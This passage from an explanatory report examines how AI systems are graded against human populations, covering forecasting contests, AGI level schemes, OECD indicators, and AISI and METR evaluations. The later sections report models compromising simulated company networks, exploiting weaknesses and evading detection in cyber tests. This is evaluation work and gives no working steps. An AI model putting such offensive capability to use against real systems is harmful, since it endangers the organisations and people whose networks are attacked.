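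As with the bar exam, a system's percentile in the Cup depends on who it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd among 1,130 forecasters in the spring 2026 Cup, placing it in the top 3%. But only 54 of those forecasters had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the bottom half. Most of the people it outranked had answered too few questions to build up a competitive total.

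A winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as good, especially over a few dozen questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) described recent successes in the Cup as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, so he had little reason to play the results down. He still thought AI forecasters were now close to the best people, which he had doubted a year before. Wilson's summer results, which come from a better-controlled comparison, also suggest this.

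### Copying the market

New questions rule out memorised answers, but a system can still use someone else's forecast. The dispute over ForecastBench is largely about this. The benchmark compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, argued in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters.

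Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Forecasters receive the current price with each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared each forecaster's accuracy with the price's. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons. One AI system and the median superforecaster came close. An entrant that repeated the price would have finished near the top of this part of the benchmark, so matching superforecasters on these questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast well on its own.

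Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised a related objection in *Not So Fast*. It argued that a system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, whereas in one case superforecasters had rightly held steady when the US central bank gave no real signal. It also reported that language models had not matched its superforecasters in client work, though it conceded that the sample was small. Its claim that Metaculus's Pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in every season no longer holds after the 2026 results.

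The objection applies only partly to the Metaculus tournaments, because the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, though they could still read the news and any public market on the same event. That access may not matter to a user who only wants an accurate probability, but it matters a great deal to someone with a question that no market covers. Evaluators can test that case by choosing such questions and reporting the results separately.

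### Skills that human exams leave out

A rank from a well-run exam or contest shows that the system scored higher than a stated share of the people who took it. It also gives some indication of how the system would do on similar new questions. The forecasting results are a better indication than the bar exam was, because they come from several seasons of new questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions, but notes that it is still unclear how well they do on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

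A further problem is that human exams omit what all the candidates can do. If a share *p* of candidates answer a question correctly, the variance of the marks on that question is *p*(1 − *p*). When everyone answers correctly, the variance is zero and the question cannot help to rank the candidates, so examiners have good reason to leave it out. This loses nothing when the candidates are people, since they could all answer the missing questions, but an AI system with uneven abilities may fail them.

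Suppose an exam has 100 questions, the median human score is 60, and a system scores 80, which puts it at the 90th percentile. The examiners then add 50 questions that every human candidate gets right. Each person's score rises by 50, so the median becomes 110 and the ranking of people stays the same. But if the system gets only 20 of the new questions right, its total is 100, and it falls from the 90th percentile to below the median.

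Real exams leave out skills of this sort. Brodeur and colleagues note that their experiments used only text, although doctors routinely notice how distressed a patient sounds and look at scans. They add that clinicians had tidied up many of the cases beforehand, which may make the models look better than they are. MYCIN benefited in the same way when doctors recognised a patient's rash for it. De Neufville mentions that forecasting bots sometimes can't read web pages that people read easily. An examiner wouldn't test a professional forecaster on that, but a live tournament does test it in bots, because a bot that can't open the relevant page has to forecast without it.

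A person who sits the final exams in medicine has already spent years on hospital wards, where supervisors would probably have noticed an inability to follow a conversation or remember a patient from the day before. The exam only has to test for what the supervisors may have missed. A language model can take the exam without this history, so a pass is weaker evidence of its other abilities. Brodeur and colleagues therefore call for trials in real patient care. An easier first step is to add a separate set of tasks that nearly all qualified people can do, and to report how many the system fails.

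## Level schemes defined by comparison with human populations

A rank in one exam or contest is weak evidence of a system's other abilities, so several groups have tried to grade AI systems across human mental work as a whole. Most of them want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The label alone is not much use. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

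### Levels of AGI

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a series of levels. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out their proposal, which grades systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples below come from the paper, which describes their placements as approximate.

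| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
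| 4: Virtuoso, since renamed Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Expert" is therefore a rank on this scale. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so graded them Emerging overall.

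The percentiles refer to "adults who possess the relevant skill". For English writing, Morris and colleagues would count only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rule excludes people who can't do the task at all, but it leaves the required level of skill undefined. In law, the skilled adults could be law students, everyone who has passed the bar exam, or practising lawyers. GPT-4's bar exam score would have earned a rating of Expert when compared with February candidates, Competent when compared with July candidates, and only Emerging when compared with first-time candidates who passed.

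The reference group also changes along the scale, from unskilled people at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4 and all humans at Level 5. This leaves a gap between Levels 1 and 2. A system that reads X-rays far better than any untrained person, but worse than the median radiologist, exceeds the description of Level 1 without reaching Level 2. Most human trainees would fall into the same gap, so the scheme is a poor guide to the lower half of a novice-to-expert scale.

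Morris and colleagues did not always compare systems with the reference group they had chosen. They placed DALL-E 2, an image generator, at the Expert level because its pictures were better than "most people are able to draw". Most people can't draw well, so beating them shows little about how DALL-E 2 ranks among illustrators. If the reference group is people who draw for a living, an Expert grade requires better work than nine out of ten of them produce. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which casts doubt on whether it met that standard.

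### The argument for ignoring process

The first of the six principles behind the levels is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Morris and colleagues reached it by comparing nine existing ideas of general intelligence, some of which depend on how a machine works. John Searle's "strong AI" requires the machine to have a mind, but Morris and colleagues object that scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could apply the definition. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI requires a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Morris and colleagues reply that today's language models perform well without learning as people do, so a resemblance to the brain can't be necessary.

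Their remaining argument, which comes from Alan Turing, is that whether a machine can think is an interesting question but separate from what it can do, which is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. They add in a footnote that research into the internal workings of neural networks may one day make processes measurable too, and that future definitions could use those measurements.

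This is a sensible choice for a scale of ranks, and it means that a system's stage can't be inferred from its level. But as with MYCIN and cholera, a system's method may affect what it does in cases that the test left out. Morris and colleagues partly address this risk by asking for a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. They also require general systems to have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Evaluators can test both abilities by observing behaviour, and both are close to what Hatano and Inagaki expected of an adaptive expert.

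Another principle is to grade a system's potential rather than its deployment, so that legal or social obstacles to using it don't lower its level. But Morris and colleagues thought that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most people did not know how to write prompts that brought out its best work. An evaluator who uses expert prompts therefore measures performance that ordinary users may never get.

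### How many tasks are "most tasks"

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks a general system must do, what share of them it must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent.

A system's grade can depend on the missing figure. For example, a hypothetical system might rank at these percentiles of skilled adults on ten tests: 99, 97, 95, 93, 92, 91, 70, 60, 55 and 20.

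| Share of tests on which it must reach the level | Grade |
|---|---|
| 60% | Expert |
| 90% | Competent |
| 100% | Emerging |

People's abilities also vary, but a jagged profile makes the problem much worse because the gap between a system's best and worst results can be so large. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels alongside the overall grade. They also suggest trying to disprove a grade by looking for tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If testers can find failures only by searching for very unusual tasks, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes.

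Later writers have still had to choose their own definitions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts on most of the mental work done on computers. Despite the word "experts", this is closest to the Competent level, which requires only about the 50th percentile of skilled people. Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, though it still fell well behind people in some areas. This is an informed opinion based on his own use of the model, not a measured rank.

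### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind returned to the missing benchmark in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting distractions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The paper divides each of the ten into more specific skills. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the shop.

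They propose to grade a system in three stages:

1. The evaluators test the system on a wide range of tasks for each ability. They keep the tasks private so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results. Some of the tasks should be easy for people, since AI systems may fail those too.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample is demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
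3. The evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each ability, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

This protocol would fix several faults in the original levels by naming the reference group, protecting the test items and reporting a profile instead of one overall grade. However, the reference group is no longer skilled adults, so percentiles from the two schemes are not interchangeable. Burnell and colleagues count legal and medical knowledge as parts of memory. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, a system at the 99th percentile for legal knowledge could know less law than every lawyer in the sample.

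A profile above the median on all ten abilities also doesn't show that a system matches half of people on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the sample, but this is true only of each ability separately. If the ten abilities were unrelated in people, the share of people who did no better on any of them than a system exactly at the median on all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, the share would be half. The real figure is somewhere in between, so most people would probably beat this system on at least one ability.

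A 99th-percentile threshold is much safer. At most 1% of people beat the system on each ability, so at most 10% (10 × 1%) beat it on at least one of the ten. The system therefore matches at least 90% of the sample on all ten, which fits Burnell and colleagues' description of a system that can match "almost anyone".

Burnell and colleagues apply their method only to three hypothetical systems. They found that existing tests were especially weak for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how the ten abilities relate to practical work. A system that can't plan will presumably struggle with long projects, but nobody knows how much moving from the 60th to the 80th percentile in planning would help. Until someone measures this, the profile meets the condition of a defined reference group but not the condition that a grade predict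 performance on new tasks.

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, inviting the public to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition between 17 March and 16 April (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. One entrant, zxsimon, reports in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* entering two tests with a partner and winning a category prize for the one on executive functions. The prizes rewarded test design, so winning one does not establish where AI systems rank among people.

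### A score against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers similar material but gives actual scores. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

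| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage, which means that neither could reliably learn something one day, such as a person's name or a new balance sheet format, and use it the next. Both also scored zero out of four points for avoiding invented facts when they retrieved what they knew.

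Adding up the points hides this sort of weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but none for storage would still be badly impaired by a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If the first three abilities in the table counted double, GPT-5 would score 66% and GPT-4 would score 35%. If the three kinds of memory counted double instead, they would score 50% and 25%. The large improvement between the models therefore does not depend on the weights, but their distance from 100% does.

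GPT-5's total of 57% is its share of the available points, not its percentile among adults. An evaluator can calculate it without testing any people, because the well-educated adult is an ideal and not a sample. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than having a degree. The questions range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the use of *contrapposto*, a way of posing figures, in Greek sculpture. Many graduates would miss the second, so the typical graduate presumably scores below 100%, but evaluators would have to test graduates to find out how far below.

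The grading also depends on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but do not fix a set of questions, and they expect graders to use the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from leaked answers and saturated tests. But two graders could choose different tests and reach different scores, so readers have to decide whether they trust the grader.

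On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so 57% shows where a leading model stood in 2025, not the current state of AI.

### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. They consist of nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision. Each scale has five levels, which are descriptions of what a system can do and don't use percentiles or points.

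The vision scale is a good example because its evidence is unusually detailed. A system reaches higher levels as it handles more kinds of scene, more variation and more tasks.

- **Level 1:** The system does one task, often nearly perfectly, in a tightly controlled setting. Most industrial applications are at this level.
- **Level 2:** It copes with changes in lighting and camera position and with some variation in what it sees, but remains specialised. Face detection is a typical task.
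- **Level 3:** It handles several types of image and more than one subtask, and copes with known variations. The vision system of a high-end self-driving car combines the route, the weather and the movement of pedestrians, for instance, but may struggle outside driving.
- **Level 4:** It works on a wide range of images, makes fine distinctions between similar objects and improves with feedback. A robot that can do many different kitchen jobs would need this level.
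- **Level 5:** It matches human vision on every task and in every condition that a person might meet, including new ones.

To find AI's current level, the experts responsible for the scale sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, focusing on those that worked fairly reliably. Half were at Level 2, many were at Levels 1 and 3, three were at Level 4 and none were at Level 5. The experts also listed 32 component skills, such as locating objects and analysing motion, and collected ratings of how well AI performs each one. The ratings came from their own literature review, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers. About a third of the skills were at Level 2. The experts concluded that Level 3 was the highest level at which AI systems performed robustly.

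The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but they share a weakness. The applications in a database are mostly built for one job, so they can't score highly on a scale that places broader systems higher. A general model that can interpret any photograph might have reached a higher level than nearly all of them. Using a chatbot as one of the three sources of ratings is also questionable, since its ratings of computer vision are likely to repeat the literature that the experts had already reviewed.

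Because the OECD's levels mainly describe breadth, a system can receive a low level even if it outperforms humans in a narrow field. The OECD puts certain planning programs at Level 2 for problem solving and also describes them as having "superhuman capacity" in well-defined fields such as logistics. Under Levels of AGI, the same programs would presumably be Level 5 Narrow AI. Neither grade is wrong, but a reader who saw only "Level 2" would form a very different impression from one who saw only "Level 5".

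One level can also cover systems with little in common. The OECD puts both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at Level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. A person choosing a companion for an elderly relative would learn more from how each system does on these separate dimensions than from the level they share.

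Unlike Google DeepMind, the OECD sometimes grades the process a system uses. At Level 1 of its language scale, a system matches keywords and follows rules written by people. For knowledge, learning and memory, the experts rate systems by analysing what their design could let them store and learn. These levels are partly stages, and two systems that produced the same output by different methods would get different grades. Grading this way can reveal a limit that a short test might miss, such as an inability to learn after training, but a design may turn out to do more than the experts expected. Many of the ratings refer to models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they are now more out of date than the descriptions of the levels.

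### The people behind a percentile

The OECD can assign most of its levels without testing anyone. A percentile is only as good as the group of people behind it, and the first difficulty is finding enough of them. Suppose a system outscores everyone in a random sample of *n* skilled adults. If a share *q* of all skilled adults are better than the system, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible:

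*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| People in the sample, all outscored | Share of skilled adults who could still be better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Outscoring ten out of ten specialists therefore doesn't establish even the Expert level, and establishing the Virtuoso level takes about 300 specialists. Few evaluators can afford to recruit 300 surgeons or security engineers. Ordinary adults are much easier to find, which is a practical reason to sample them, as Burnell and colleagues did, but outscoring them is weak evidence of expertise.

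These figures also depend on the sample being random. Volunteers may be keener than their colleagues, or have more free time because they are less in demand. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how the system compares with the people who volunteer, but it doesn't correct this sort of bias.

A system's level also depends on how hard the human participants try. Suppose skilled adults who try hard average 60 marks on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and a system scores 68. If the human scores follow a bell curve, the system is at the 79th percentile, which is Competent. If the participants are bored or badly paid and all score five marks lower, the same system moves to the 90th percentile, which is Expert. An exam that decides someone's career avoids this problem, but a research study has to give participants a reason to try, for example by paying for correct answers.

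A short time limit has a similar effect, because it lowers human scores on hard problems but may not affect a fast system. A test with no time limit could favour people instead, especially if they can look things up. No single limit is correct, but readers need to know which one was used, and the *HumanVQA* audit found that benchmark reports almost never state it.

Tools are harder to equalise than time. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the system, but they point out that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if everyone can search the internet. Morris and colleagues note that the fairest comparison may involve tools that people already use. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, an evaluator should compare it with drivers whose cars have modern safety features, because those are the drivers it would replace. As more professionals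 work with AI, a realistic human baseline will increasingly include AI, so a system could fall in rank without getting worse.

For AI systems, the software around the model is also a kind of tool. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the testers' standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The same model would therefore rank very differently depending on which score was used. Burnell and colleagues think that evaluators should grade the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

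### Beyond the best humans

A percentile can't go above 100, so AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at Level 5 of the DeepMind scale for chess, and finding out which is better would require having them play each other. Level 5 is also hard to establish in fields without a world champion. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in their sample on every ability, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of 1,000 people is usually better than the best of 100, so a system could be graded superhuman in a small study but not in a larger one.

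Morris and colleagues expect that superhuman systems might do things that people can't, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Every human would score zero on these tasks, so a system that succeeded once in a hundred attempts and one that never failed would both outrank every human, and the comparison wouldn't distinguish between them. A measure in the task's own units would. For example, researchers can report how far AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are from shapes measured in a laboratory, whether or not any person could have made those predictions.

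A percentile rank against humans doesn't measure how hard a problem is if no human has solved it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). If the hypothesis were a test with one question, every earlier mathematician would score zero and the proof would rank above all of them. A proof of an obscure conjecture that nobody had spent more than an afternoon on would get the same percentile. The Riemann proof is so impressive because mathematicians had tried and failed for 167 years, which the percentile doesn't reflect. The proof also doesn't show how Claude would rank at ordinary mathematical work, such as checking a colleague's paper,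 where the human scores are not all zero.

It is also unclear who or what should receive the grade. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". At the third level of a separate autonomy scale by Morris and colleagues, a person and an AI collaborate as equals. At the fourth, the AI drives the work and the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks. By Alpöge's account, the project seems to have moved from the third level towards the fourth, so a single label for Claude's role would be wrong for part of the work.

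The partner can also be another AI system. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations that describe fluids. An unreleased internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the whole achievement, because abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to one of them.

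To grade Claude apart from its partner, an evaluator would need to test each alone on comparable problems. Even then, there may be no way to divide the credit. If a mathematician alone solves two problems out of 20, the model alone solves five, and together they solve 12, at least five of the 12 were beyond either alone.

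## Task sets graded by the experience or time a person would need

Evaluators can grade tasks by difficulty, which a percentile doesn't measure. They estimate how much experience or working time a person would need for each task, then record which tasks an AI system completes. AISI's cybersecurity suite is the fullest working example, with four levels from novice to expert and results going back to 2023.

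### AISI's four levels

The suite consists of 96 "capture-the-flag" challenges. Each one hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a small self-contained computer system, and a model succeeds if it finds a weakness and retrieves the text. A program can check the flag, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. AISI uses 70 of the challenges to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Typical person at this level | Cybersecurity experience | Tasks, of 70 |
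|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Data analyst or engineer | Little or none | 18 |
| Apprentice | Early-career security worker | About 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | Specialist in one area of security | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | 10 years or more | 8 |

The summary of AISI's December 2025 report gives apprentices less than one year of experience, but the glossary gives them one to three years. The lower figure is more likely a slip than a change to the tasks. It could still mislead readers, because matching people in their first year of work is less impressive for a model than matching people in their third.

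The years of experience are only a rough guide, and the levels are best understood as informed judgements about skill. AISI's glossary also places "less-skilled hackers for hire" at apprentice level and ransomware developers at practitioner level, and nobody has reliable employment records for either group.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and 50% by 2025. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives approximate figures for the other levels, taken from AISI's charts.

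| Level | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | about 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | about 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | about 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 73% | 50 million |

Among tasks with the same token budget, Mythos Preview did worse at the higher level, as expected from the scale. It appears to do better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, but it had 20 times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks.

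OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it completed 71.4% of expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, such as five at each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only three more attempts than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score had fallen from 73% in April, perhaps because AISI had changed some tasks or repeated the runs. That drop is larger than the gap between the two models.

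Newer models score close to the maximum on many tests of this type. In September 2026, the testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own suite of single challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% in vulnerability research, up from Sol's 85%, and 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94%. However, Astra averaged only 52% at evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%.

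### Why a task level is not yet a grade for a system

An evaluator who wants to assign Mythos Preview a level must choose what share of the tasks at that level it has to complete. If the threshold is 50%, Mythos Preview is an expert. If it is 80%, Mythos Preview is a practitioner. At 90%, it passes at practitioner level but fails at the lower apprentice level, so the scale gives no clear answer. AISI avoids the problem by publishing the percentages without choosing a threshold.

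The percentages also can't show how Mythos Preview compares with experts. Many people with ten years' experience may still fail a task that usually requires it, especially if they specialise in another branch of security. If a test had eight expert tasks, two from each of four branches, experts who each knew two branches well would typically complete four tasks, or 50%, and a model that completed 73% would outrank most of them. If most experts could complete seven of the eight tasks, the same model would rank below most of them.

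An evaluator could check whether the tasks are graded correctly by giving them to people with one, five and fifteen years of experience. A task that beginners complete as often as veterans doesn't belong at expert level. The results would also provide a human baseline. Measuring what a beginner could do with the model's help would take a separate trial with users.

### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens before it finds the flag fails the attempt. AISI found that GPT-5.5 sometimes failed to complete one of the suite's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but always completed it without the limit. The model evidently had the skill, so the limit caused the failures.

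A limit of 2.5 million tokens is also a small budget in dollars. AISI reports that 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2, far less than several hours of a security specialist's work. An attacker or a company could easily spend more, so results under this limit are a poor estimate of what they could achieve.

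Changing the software around a model can have a similar effect to a larger token budget. In 2025, AISI spent two weeks improving a model's instructions and tools, which raised its success rate on a set of practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best software, the model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it otherwise needed.

AISI keeps using the small token budget because it allows a fair comparison between models from different years. Its comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, suggests that their position relative to other models changes little with the budget. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 both on the 70 tasks with 2.5 million tokens and on the full suite with 50 million. But recent models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a fixed small budget probably understates progress.

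### Long operations and defended networks

An attack on a real company consists of many steps that depend on one another. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Small failure rates compound over such a sequence. If a model had a 93% chance of completing each step and couldn't recover from a failure, it would have about a 10% chance (0.93³²) of completing all 32. Real agents can retry, and the steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a model that succeeds at isolated tasks may still fail at a whole operation.

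In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole sequence in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks, but on the simulated network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 was therefore about seven months behind the leading closed models on the long operation and four months behind on the separate tasks. AISI treats the seven-month gap as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked a security skill or because it failed to follow a long plan through.

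A sequence of tasks can also leave some of a model's skills untested if it gets stuck early. Mythos Preview failed to complete *Cooling Tower*, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes first, so its failure doesn't show how it would handle the industrial part. A later version of the model completed *Cooling Tower* in three of ten attempts.

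Both simulations leave out much of what makes real networks hard to attack. No defenders respond to an intruder, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run, is more realistic. It has stronger security controls and no planted attack route, and AISI reports that the models found routes nobody had intended. Models can therefore solve more than puzzles built to have a solution, but Irregular's result suggests that strong defences still matter. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

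### Eight expert tasks

The number of tasks at the top level limits how much anyone can conclude from them. Suppose a model completes six of eight expert tasks (75%). If those eight are a random sample of all the tasks an evaluator might call expert-level, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on all such tasks runs from about 35% to 97%. The model could fail most expert tasks or complete nearly all of them. Even 15 successes out of 21 (71.4%) would leave an interval of about 48% to 89%.

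Repeating each task five or ten times doesn't help much, because a model often succeeds at a task every time or fails every time. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide far less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. AISI allows for this in its December 2025 report by calculating the standard error as the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a model that always completes six of eight tasks and never completes the other two, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Two standard errors above 75% is more than 100%, so the method is only approximate with so few tasks.

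These calculations also assume that the tasks are a fair sample. If the designers choose expert tasks mainly from branches of security where flags are easy to check, adding more such tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

### Time horizons

AISI's four-level scale is coarse, and its top level has no upper limit. Grading tasks by how long an expert needs can distinguish a two-hour task from a ten-hour one. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known version, the time horizon, in March 2025. A system's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the system completes with a stated chance of success.

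METR has people attempt software tasks under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI system on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

*p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2. For an 80% chance, *(t/h)ᵝ* must equal 1/4.

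Suppose two systems each have a 50% horizon of eight hours, but *β* is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first system's 80% horizon is then two hours, while the second's is only 30 minutes. Reporting only the 50% horizon would make them look equal, although someone who needs reliable work would much prefer the first.

AISI applies METR's method to its cybersecurity suite and now concentrates on 80% horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, has an estimated 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes an expert 16 minutes, provided the task resembles those in the suite. A higher token limit would probably lengthen the horizon, and the figure doesn't indicate how well Sonnet 4.5 would do on legal tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

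The 16 minutes also doesn't measure how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a reverse-engineering challenge (working out what a program does without its source code) that took human experts hours and GPT-5.5 just over ten minutes.

A system may reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others, so the horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR estimated at the time to be about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a person needs is evidently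 only part of what makes a task hard for GPT-5.

### Horizons so far

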